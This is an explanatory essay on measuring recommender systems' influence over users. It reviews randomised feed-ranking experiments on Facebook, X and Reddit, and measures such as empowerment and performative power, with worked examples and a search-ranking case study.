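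Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-term ranker would manipulate preferences, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice. Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had put recommenders based on reinforcement learning into live products, and that how to measure the problem in such systems was still an open question. The 2026 campaign experiment adds evidence from real users that retraining can make a temporary change last, but it doesn't show that a ranker learned to cause the change.

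### Can users protect themselves?

A good argument for leaving the feed's rating low is that users choose what to click and can respond to a ranker that serves them badly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that content affects them and cut back on it. In the model, these users can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions while still getting some value from the platform.

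*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically. It also uses the psychological idea of hedonic adaptation to argue that opinions may return to a baseline after a temporary change. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) show mathematically that users acting together can make a neglected item more visible by deliberately interacting with it, and that this can leave users better off overall.

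These defences work best when people notice the influence. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants rated songs after seeing a system's prediction of whether they would like them. The predictions changed their ratings, particularly when they trusted the system, and they trusted it more when it was accurate. If this also applies to feeds, people may resist a ranker's influence less when it predicts well.

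A ranker also competes with friends, family, newspapers and advertising. Chan and colleagues find evidence both for and against the claim that social media contributes to political polarisation, mental health problems and the spread of fake news. They still advise caution because of the platforms' size.

But a large reach alone doesn't establish harm. If an alarm clock app with 100 million users changes nobody's life for the worse, N × Δp is zero. Reach shows how much a small effect would matter, which is a good reason to measure the effect. Until someone has, "unknown" is a more accurate rating than "low" or "high".

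### Direct for the feed, indirect for a vote

Whether "mediated" is the right description of a feed depends on the outcome the assessor has in mind:

| Outcome | What comes between the ranking and the outcome |
|---|---|
| Which posts a user sees first | Nothing |
| Whether a user clicks on a post | The user's choice |
| Whether a user buys a product | The click, the price, the user's budget and other people's advice |
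| How a user votes | Many posts and choices, along with the campaign, the news and conversations with friends |

A ranker affects the first outcome as directly as a PID controller affects a valve, and it has nearly full control of its environment. But it is one of many influences on a vote, and an effect on clicks may fade before it changes how people vote.

The ranking may also affect people other than the reader. Suppose a small bakery finds most of its customers through a social media feed, and a new ranking formula moves its posts down where few people scroll. The bakery loses its audience at once, though nobody decided that it should. Showing that the same formula had changed an election result would require evidence about each step from the feed to the vote.

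## What experiments show that ranking changes

Experiments show that a new ranking can greatly change what people see without any detectable effect on what they think. Researchers have run these experiments on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Twitter (now X), measuring what people saw, what they did on the platform, what they thought about politics and how they felt. They chose at random who got the new ranking and compared them with people who kept the old one. Without this comparison, a change in users' behaviour, such as angrier posts, might be due to the news rather than the ranking.

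### The 61-million-person voting experiment

The best-known experiment on a social network tested a voting message rather than ranking. It included about 61 million Facebook users on the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010. Almost all saw a message encouraging them to vote, with photographs of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Small comparison groups saw the message without photographs or no message at all. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, compared a sample of users with public voting records. They estimated that the message with photographs produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through the recipients' friends.

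Jones, Bond and colleagues (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting. They had reason to expect a weaker result, because voters in a major election already hear the same advice from many other sources.

A small effect on each user can therefore add up to many votes. But Facebook added a message without changing how it ranked posts. The message also prompted users to vote that day, whereas a ranking formula reorders thousands of posts without prompting any specific action.

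### How the ranking experiments worked

Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, ran several experiments with academic researchers. One replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. A third showed people fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

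Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

Later teams worked without the platforms' help. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant and the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because everyone rated both sets, the study measures reactions to particular posts, not the effect of using one kind of feed for weeks.

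In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to keep to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Other researchers wrote their own rankings. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed before it appears. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostile or undemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four kinds counted as hostile. One experiment moved these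 posts down the feed, and a parallel one added more of them. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this technique to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. They compared the platforms' normal rankings with five alternatives:

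- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, in which liberals took typically conservative positions or the reverse.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
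- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

| Study | Platform | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | More than 20,000 on each | 3 months in 2020 |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter | 806 | One survey in February 2023 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks in summer 2023 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days in summer 2024, after 3 days of normal use |
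| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months from September 2024 |

All these participants were in the United States. The studies report many effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people or posts differ. An effect of 0.1 SD is a tenth of the typical distance from the average.

### What people saw

Changing the ranking had large effects on exposure. On Facebook, according to Iyer, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, so which feed is preferable depends on whether the aim is to protect users from falsehoods or from insults. The chronological feed also reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and from politically opposed sources from 20.7% to 18.7%.

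Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured popular posts in 2023. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm reduced news organisations' share of posts from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3%, and raised political activists' share from 21.5% to 27.3%. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, and of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%.

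Milli and colleagues found that the tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than the chronological tweets, each by 0.24 SD. The writers of those tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Both sets depended on whom the participant followed, so people's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference.

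The Facebook figures are less reliable than they look because the normal algorithm changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Some of these reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources dropped by about 24% after election day.

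A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for about half of the reported difference between the feeds. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithmic feed had 59.1 units for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units, without them. That is about 22% below the chronological feed. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the changes, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

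Guess and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, which answers the charge that they overgeneralised about algorithms. But readers could not learn from that caution that the algorithm in the comparison group was changing, or how it had ranked posts before. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could alter its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it. Independent studies do not involve the company, but a platform can still change its ranking partway through without telling anyone.

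### What people did

People generally used algorithmic feeds more than chronological ones. Guess and colleagues found that participants on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active on both. Among X users who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological feed.

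In Gauthier and colleagues' study, turning the algorithm on also made participants more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 SD, but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts. Turning it off caused no noticeable unfollowing.

The alternative rankings had little effect on platform activity. Piccardi and colleagues reduced people's exposure to hostile posts by about 91% without significantly affecting likes, reposts or time spent on X. Stray and colleagues' five rankings together reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The researchers could only change feeds on desktop computers, though, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

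Time spent on a platform is also an unreliable measure of what people want. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they rated. The algorithm's choices scored only 0.06 standard deviations better than the chronological ones overall, and its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations worse.

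A platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant had rated most highly. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents, but it contained about as much hostility towards those opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and people's exposure to their own side did not rise. The simulation used about 20 tweets per person, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from could get a different result.

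### What people thought

Most of the experiments measured *affective polarization*, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the other one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

| Change in ranking | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram | No significant effect on polarization |
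| X's algorithm turned on or off | No significant effect on polarization |
| Hostile posts moved down on X | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Hostile posts added on X | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Five alternative rankings, taken together | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Removing reshared posts had no significant effect on polarization either, nor did reducing posts from like-minded sources. In the second experiment, exposure to like-minded sources fell by about a third, with no measurable change in any of eight political attitudes.

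Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for moving hostile posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or twice the estimate. The results are more credible because the two experiments had opposite effects, as they should if hostile posts make people dislike the other party. About three-quarters of participants also said the extension had not affected their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

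In Stray and colleagues' trial, the rankings reduced the overall polarization index by 0.027 SD. Only two of the five had a significant effect individually: *Add News*, at 0.044 SD, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, at 0.042 SD. People became warmer towards the other party but also cooler towards their own, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The trial found no significant effect on empathy with political opponents, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news. With ten main outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, about every second trial would be expected to produce a false positive, so the polarization result needs a replication.

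Opinions on particular issues moved more easily. When Gauthier and colleagues turned on X's algorithm for people who had been using the chronological feed, their political views became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index. For example, 40.9% of them expressed a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change.

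Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people kept following the accounts they had found through it, and so still saw those accounts' posts. To check, they compared participants' chronological feeds, which contain only posts from followed accounts. After seven weeks, people who had used the algorithm had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in these feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

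This may also explain why the chronological feed on Facebook did not change attitudes. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the study may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They made up only about a quarter of the sample, and many had probably used the algorithmic feed before, because it was the default. The X experiment is therefore an imperfect test of the effect of first using the algorithmic feed.

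### How people felt

Ranking affected emotions quickly, but there is little sign that the effects lasted. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while reading their feeds. On a 100-point scale, moving hostile posts down reduced anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7, and adding hostile posts increased anger by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. When they asked about the whole week in a survey afterwards, they found no significant difference.

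The tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected also made participants in Milli and colleagues' study angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as happier. A platform that measured only happiness would conclude that its algorithm was working well and miss the increase in negative emotions.

Using X with or without its algorithm for seven weeks made no significant difference to life satisfaction, and Stray and colleagues' rankings had no significant effect on wellbeing. Participants in the Stray study did report slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. *Add News*, which also reduced polarization, and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and opinions that contradict one's own may be unpleasant to read, or that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued.

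### Writers, news outlets and friends

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users. Suppose a political columnist has 200,000 followers, and 20 of them are in a trial of a ranking that hides angry posts from half of the followers it applies to. When she writes an angry post, it reaches ten fewer readers, so she has no reason to write differently. If the platform adopted the ranking for everyone, the post would reach 100,000 fewer, and she might well change her tone.

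The trial can't detect this change, however large its sample. Let Y(a, b) be the average outcome for a user whose own feed has ranking a while everyone else's has ranking b, where 0 is the old ranking and 1 the new one. The effect of a full launch is

$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{what the trial measures}}+\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{what it leaves out}}$$

The trial leaves out effects that arise because other people's feeds have changed. On X, news organisations' share of the algorithmic feed was less than half their share of the chronological feed. An outlet might respond by writing more sensational headlines, or it might close. Both groups in an experiment would then see the same headlines, so comparing the groups would show no difference.

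A similar problem is that people with chronological feeds in the Facebook experiment still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm influenced them indirectly. The voting experiment suggests that such effects can be large, since most of its estimated extra votes came through friends.

Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to reduce polarization more than their trial did, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and writers would have a reason to be more constructive. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure it. Writers might instead learn to write posts that score well on the classifier but are just as divisive.

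A platform could measure more of these effects by changing the ranking for whole cities or countries and comparing them with others. This comparison would have far fewer units, so small effects would be harder to detect, and posts would still spread between places with different rankings.

### Weeks and years

Extending the results of a short trial in a straight line would be a mistake, because the effect must level off and may fade as people get used to the new feed. If moving hostile posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards their opponents every week, the total after a year would be about 110 degrees, on a scale that stops at 100.

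It is just as hard to extrapolate from a short trial that finds no effect. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimate that affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 SD a year. If social media had caused the entire increase and a chronological feed reversed it at the same rate, three months of that feed would reduce polarization by less than 0.007 SD. The Facebook study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.032 SD or more, so it would probably have missed a change that small.

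The example shows only that the experiment couldn't settle the question. It doesn't make social media a likely cause of the whole increase. Polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before these platforms existed, and many other countries with widespread internet access have not polarized in the same way.

The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's authors works, also suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than party identity, which may take much longer than several weeks to change. Stray and colleagues think their six-month trial probably captured the settled effects of the new rankings, because people usually take about three months to adapt to a change. But that estimate comes from the technology industry's experience of how people use platforms, and political loyalties may take longer to settle.

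### Reading the results together

Stray and colleagues found a 0.027 SD reduction in polarization. The Facebook study did not report an effect, but a reduction of that size is slightly smaller than the study could reliably detect. Both results are therefore compatible with a small effect.

The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed removes all of the algorithm's effects, good and bad. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile political content, so they had a better chance of detecting its effect. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility between parties by changing what its algorithm promotes, even if removing the algorithm would achieve little.

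Immediate reactions don't reliably predict lasting ones. The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents as they read them. But in an experiment a few months later, seven weeks of using the same platform's algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarization. A survey taken while people scroll can identify posts that upset them, but only a longer trial can show whether the feeling lasts.

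The results justify a high rating for a feed's influence on what people see. Its average effect on feelings about political parties over weeks or months appears to be small, but its effect on some current opinions can be larger. Even a small average effect could matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, which ratings based on permissions leave out. A regulator could use the trials to reject the claim that switching Facebook users to a chronological feed for three months transforms their politics, but not the claim that ten years of ranking by engagement has changed how politicians and newspapers write.

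## Measuring influence that does not pass through actuators

Trials of new rankings show that a feed can greatly change what people see and, to a lesser extent, what they think. To rate that influence, an assessor needs a measure that doesn't depend on motors, valves or payments. One candidate is empowerment, from research on robots and animals, which measures how many different results a system can bring about and then detect. The other is performative power, from research on digital platforms, which measures how much an operator could change its users' behaviour.

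### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a general goal for an animal or robot that has no particular task, which is to seek situations in which it has more options. The paper measures options using *channel capacity*, a concept from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line, for example, is the most information that the received signal can carry, on average, about the signal sent. For a robot, the actions are the signal sent, the surroundings are the line, and the robot's later sensor readings are the signal received.

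If A is the action and S the later reading, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

Here p(a) is how often the system uses each action, p(s | a) is the probability of reading s after action a, and p(s) is the overall probability of that reading. The maximum is over every possible mix of actions. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

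Take a motorised window blind with four positions and a light sensor that can tell all four apart. If the blind uses each position a quarter of the time, every reading has a probability of 1/4 overall and follows with certainty from one position. The empowerment is

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \log_2 \frac{1}{1/4} = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If the sensor can only tell light from dark, the empowerment falls to 1 bit. At night every position of the blind gives the same reading, so the empowerment is zero even though the blind still moves.

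It also matters when the reading is taken. If a steam valve takes ten minutes to warm a tank, a thermometer reading taken after one minute gives zero bits. For a system that takes several actions in a row, A is the whole sequence and S is the reading after the last one.

Empowerment describes what a system could do, regardless of what it normally does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares this to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A simple formula and a sophisticated learning program would therefore have the same empowerment if they controlled the same valve and read the same thermometer, as an assessor would want from a measure of access.

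### Two bits on a scale from 0 to 1

In a footnote about the impact levels in their efficacy matrix, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to an empowerment value between 0 and 1, which they attribute to Klyubin and colleagues. They propose that impact is constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67.

The 2005 definition doesn't produce such a value because channel capacity is measured in bits and can exceed 1, as it does for the blind. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N equally likely, distinguishable states amounts to log₂ N bits, so a system with perfect control over 1,024 such states has 10 bits.

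An assessor could get a number between 0 and 1 by dividing the empowerment by its largest possible value. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an upper limit of T log₂ |A| for a sequence of T steps with |A| possible actions at each. Dividing by this limit can reverse the ranking:

| One-step device | Possible actions | Distinguishable results | Empowerment | Divided by the limit |
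|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp switch | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1.0 |
| Window blind | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Plant controller | 1,024 | 32 | 5 bits | 0.5 |

With Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's cut-offs, the lamp switch would have comprehensive impact and the plant controller only intermediate impact. The divided figure measures how much of a system's repertoire makes a detectable difference, not how much the system can change. The matrix doesn't depend on the footnote, since an assessor can still choose the levels by judgement.

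### What the bits leave out

Even the undivided figure is a poor measure of risk because it gives all distinguishable results equal weight. A switch for a porch light and a switch for a reactor's cooling pump each score one bit if a sensor shows whether the equipment is on.

Empowerment also doesn't measure how many people a system affects. A program that can only turn a siren on or off has one bit of empowerment, whether ten people hear the siren or a million. A program that could choose separately for each of a million people whether they hear it would have up to a million bits, but only because it would have a million separate choices.

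Effects that the system never senses don't count. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense the box's position. The box could still hit someone. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left out such effects because an animal or robot can only be guided by what it can perceive. They mention that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, though you would never know you had this control.

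For a recommender system, this makes the score depend on what the company records. Ten posts can appear in about 3.6 million orders, which is nearly 22 bits of choice. But if the company records only which post the user clicks first, or that the user clicks none, there are 11 possible readings, so the empowerment over one visit is at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If the company recorded nothing, the empowerment would be zero, however much the feed upset people. Recording how long the user looks at each post, as well as the first click, can raise the empowerment without changing what the feed does to the user.

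An assessor could replace the company's records with their own sensor, such as a monthly survey of users' moods. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as a choice about which parts of the future state matter. It also notes that the measure for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting ones, which would make it difficult to apply to the pricing programs that respond to each other's prices. To calculate the capacity, the assessor would have to know how every possible ranking affects the survey answers, and could then more simply report the size of those effects.

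### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure based on the size of effects. It is the largest average change that an operator could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

$$D(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big], \qquad P = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} D(f)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

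- n is the number of users and u is one of them.
- ℱ is the set of changes the operator could make, such as new ranking formulas, and f is one of them.
- D(f) is the average change that f would cause.
- z(u) is the outcome for user u under the current algorithm, such as hours spent watching a certain kind of video.
- z_f(u) is what the outcome would be if the operator adopted f.
- dist is a rule for measuring how far apart two outcomes are.
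- 𝔼 is the average over chance, because a user might behave differently on another day.
- sup, short for supremum, picks out the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest one.

Suppose a video platform has three users and two possible new rankings. The outcome is weekly hours of gambling videos, and the distance is the difference in hours, ignoring its sign:

| | Now | Under f₁ | Under f₂ |
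|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average distance from now | | 1 | 2 |

The distances under f₂ are 3, 3 and 0, which average 2. This is the larger of the two results, so P is 2 hours per user. Ana's drop doesn't cancel Ben's rise, although the average viewing time is unchanged.

Any one measured effect gives a lower bound on P, because the largest effect in a set is at least as large as any one of them. Someone who has tested only f₁ knows that P is at least 1 hour. A randomised trial can also understate an effect, because it usually compares group averages, which hide changes in opposite directions. A trial of f₂ would find no average effect, even though two of the three users changed their habits a great deal.

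The feed trials can therefore give lower bounds for the outcomes they measured. A trial that finds no effect gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for every platform and so doesn't show that P is small.

### Learning about users and steering them

Performative power also limits what a company can gain by influencing its users. Krueger and colleagues used a simulated news site to show that influence can make people easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning* what people already do.

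Let R_learn be the average prediction error, after launch, of a program that the company fitted to its existing data, and R_best the lowest error it could reach by taking its own influence into account. Hardt and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{learn}} \le R_{\text{best}} + 4LP$$

where L is the most that the error can change when the data change by one unit. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.04. When P is close to zero, the company has almost no reason to steer, at least for the sake of accuracy. A high P shows only that steering might pay. Whether the company does it is a separate question.

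### When people can go elsewhere

Competition and good alternatives reduce performative power in Hardt and colleagues' model. The people in the model adapt to an algorithm to get a favourable decision, much as video makers change their titles or running times so that a platform will recommend them. If a recommendation is worth v to a video maker and the best alternative is worth b, then

$$P \le 2L \max(0,\; v - b)$$

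Here L converts the cost of a change into the distance the assessor has chosen, and equals 1 if that distance is the cost itself.

Suppose a recommendation is worth $100 to a video maker who could get $70 by selling the video elsewhere. The maker will spend at most $30 on pleasing the algorithm. The current version of the video and the version they would make under a new algorithm are therefore each at most $30 away from the one they would have made freely. The two versions can be at most $60 apart, which explains the factor of 2. Without an alternative, the limit would be $200. If the alternative were also worth $100, P would be zero, even for a platform with no direct competitor.

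In a second version of the model, two firms offer the same service and everyone chooses whichever treats them better. Neither firm can sustain a rule that loses money. When both firms use the same rule and neither would gain by changing it, each has zero performative power. Hardt and colleagues compare this to the classical economic result that two firms selling identical goods can be enough to remove any power over price.

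Social networks are far from this ideal, because someone who leaves may lose contact with friends or followers. The result also concerns one firm acting alone. Hardt and colleagues point out that firms in a competitive market could still shift people's behaviour substantially if they colluded, and the pricing experiments suggest that programs may learn to collude without an agreement.

### Swapping two items

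Hardt and colleagues propose the *discrete display design* to estimate P for a real recommender. It relies on the platform showing items in separate slots, so a tiny change in scores can switch two items.

Suppose a ranker scores one item 0.81 and another 0.80, putting the first in the top slot and the second just below it. If the platform lowers the first score by 0.02, the items change places. Hardt and colleagues let the set ℱ contain every change to the scores no larger than the biggest gap between any user's top two scores. At least one of these changes swaps the top two items for every user at once.

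Now let β be the average effect of the swap on whether a user consumes the item that was originally on top. If what one user consumes doesn't depend on what the platform shows to others, then

$$P \ge \beta$$

Researchers have often measured position effects for other reasons, so an assessor can reuse their results. Hardt and colleagues take their estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, here in the score that decides which advert goes first. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first brought 4.8 more clicks per 1,000 displays, a 21% increase on the second slot's rate of about 23.

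The assumption about other users is reasonable for adverts, since few people discuss which one appeared first, but it is much weaker for a social network, where users repost what they see.

### An experiment on Google's search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran their own test in *An engine not a camera*, using a browser extension they built called Powermeter, which rearranged Google and Bing results before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide adverts and shopping boxes. On Bing it only swapped the first two results. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice.

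Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers could use 45,625. They discarded each person's first four days, in case people behaved differently just after joining the study.

On Google, the first ordinary result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%:

| Change on Google | Clicks lost by the result that moved down |
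|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | More than 50% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |

Whichever result appeared at the top got the most clicks on average. But Google's original first result got more clicks in that position than the others did, so relevance also mattered.

The researchers also estimated how many clicks the first result lost when Google added other material to the page. The extension could hide material but not add it, so they used the page with the material hidden as the baseline. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, the box alone reduced clicks on the first result by 23%. Adverts and boxes together reduced them by 44%, or by 66% if the result also moved down one place. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

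Moving the first result to third place reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so performative power P is at least 0.27 clicks per search for that outcome. The one-place move gives a weaker lower bound of 0.19.

The study's example was the European Commission's case against Google. In 2017 the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down the results and put its own in a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those arriving while the site is among the top two results. If a small rearrangement would lose the rival an average of 53% of these visitors, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic.

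The researchers contacted participants personally, so the sample may not represent search users in general. Moving the first result down two places had an effect similar to one the Commission had reported for the United Kingdom, which is somewhat reassuring. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but that finding is based on only about 600 searches.

### Average and total influence

P is an average, so it doesn't grow with the number of users. Two platforms that could each change viewing time by 0.1 hours a week per user have the same P, even if one has 50,000 users and the other 100 million. To find the total influence, an assessor can multiply by the number of users:

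$$\text{total influence} = n \times P$$

The ranking of two platforms can then reverse, as in this invented example:

| | Hobby site | Video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 100 million |
| P, in hours a week per user | 2 | 0.1 |
| Total, in hours a week | 100,000 | 10 million |

The hobby site has 20 times the influence over each user, while the video platform has 100 times the influence in total. A parent deciding which site a child may use would care about influence per user, and a regulator deciding which company to inspect would probably care more about total influence. A legal threshold based only on the number of users doesn't measure either one.

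The total must use the same unit as the average. The search experiment averaged over searches, so an assessor would multiply its average by the number of searches. Someone who searches 100 times a day would then count 100 times as much as someone who searches once a day.

Neither figure shows how the influence is distributed. An average of 0.1 hours could mean six minutes for every user, or ten hours for one user in a hundred and nothing for the rest. If the outcome is time spent on gambling videos, the second case is probably much worse, so an assessor should also estimate effects on groups that may be more vulnerable, such as teenagers or people with a history of addiction.

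### Who chooses the outcome?

Hardt and colleagues let the assessor choose the users, the outcome, the distance and the set of possible changes. This makes the measure flexible, but it also means the assessor's choices can strongly affect the result. For X's feed, an assessor will find a large effect if the outcome is the posts people see, but a small one if it is their feelings about political parties.

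The choice of distance measure can matter as much. Moving the first search result down one place reduced its clicks by 0.19 per search, about 40 times the difference of 0.0048 clicks between the two advertising slots. But people rarely click on adverts in either slot. As a share of clicks in the top slot, the loss is 44% for the search result and about 17% for the advert, so the search result's loss is less than three times the advert's.

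The set of possible changes needs limits too. If it includes closing the service, P is at least the average time people now spend on it, which only measures popularity. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this by testing small rearrangements that a search engine could easily make. They acknowledge that the investigator has to choose a meaningful version of the measure, which takes considerable knowledge of the subject.

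An operator that rates its own system would have a reason to choose an outcome its algorithm barely affects. A regulator could prevent this by setting the outcome, the distance and the permitted changes before anyone collects data. It would also need to use the same ones for every platform it wants to compare, because a score in clicks can't be ranked against a score in hours.

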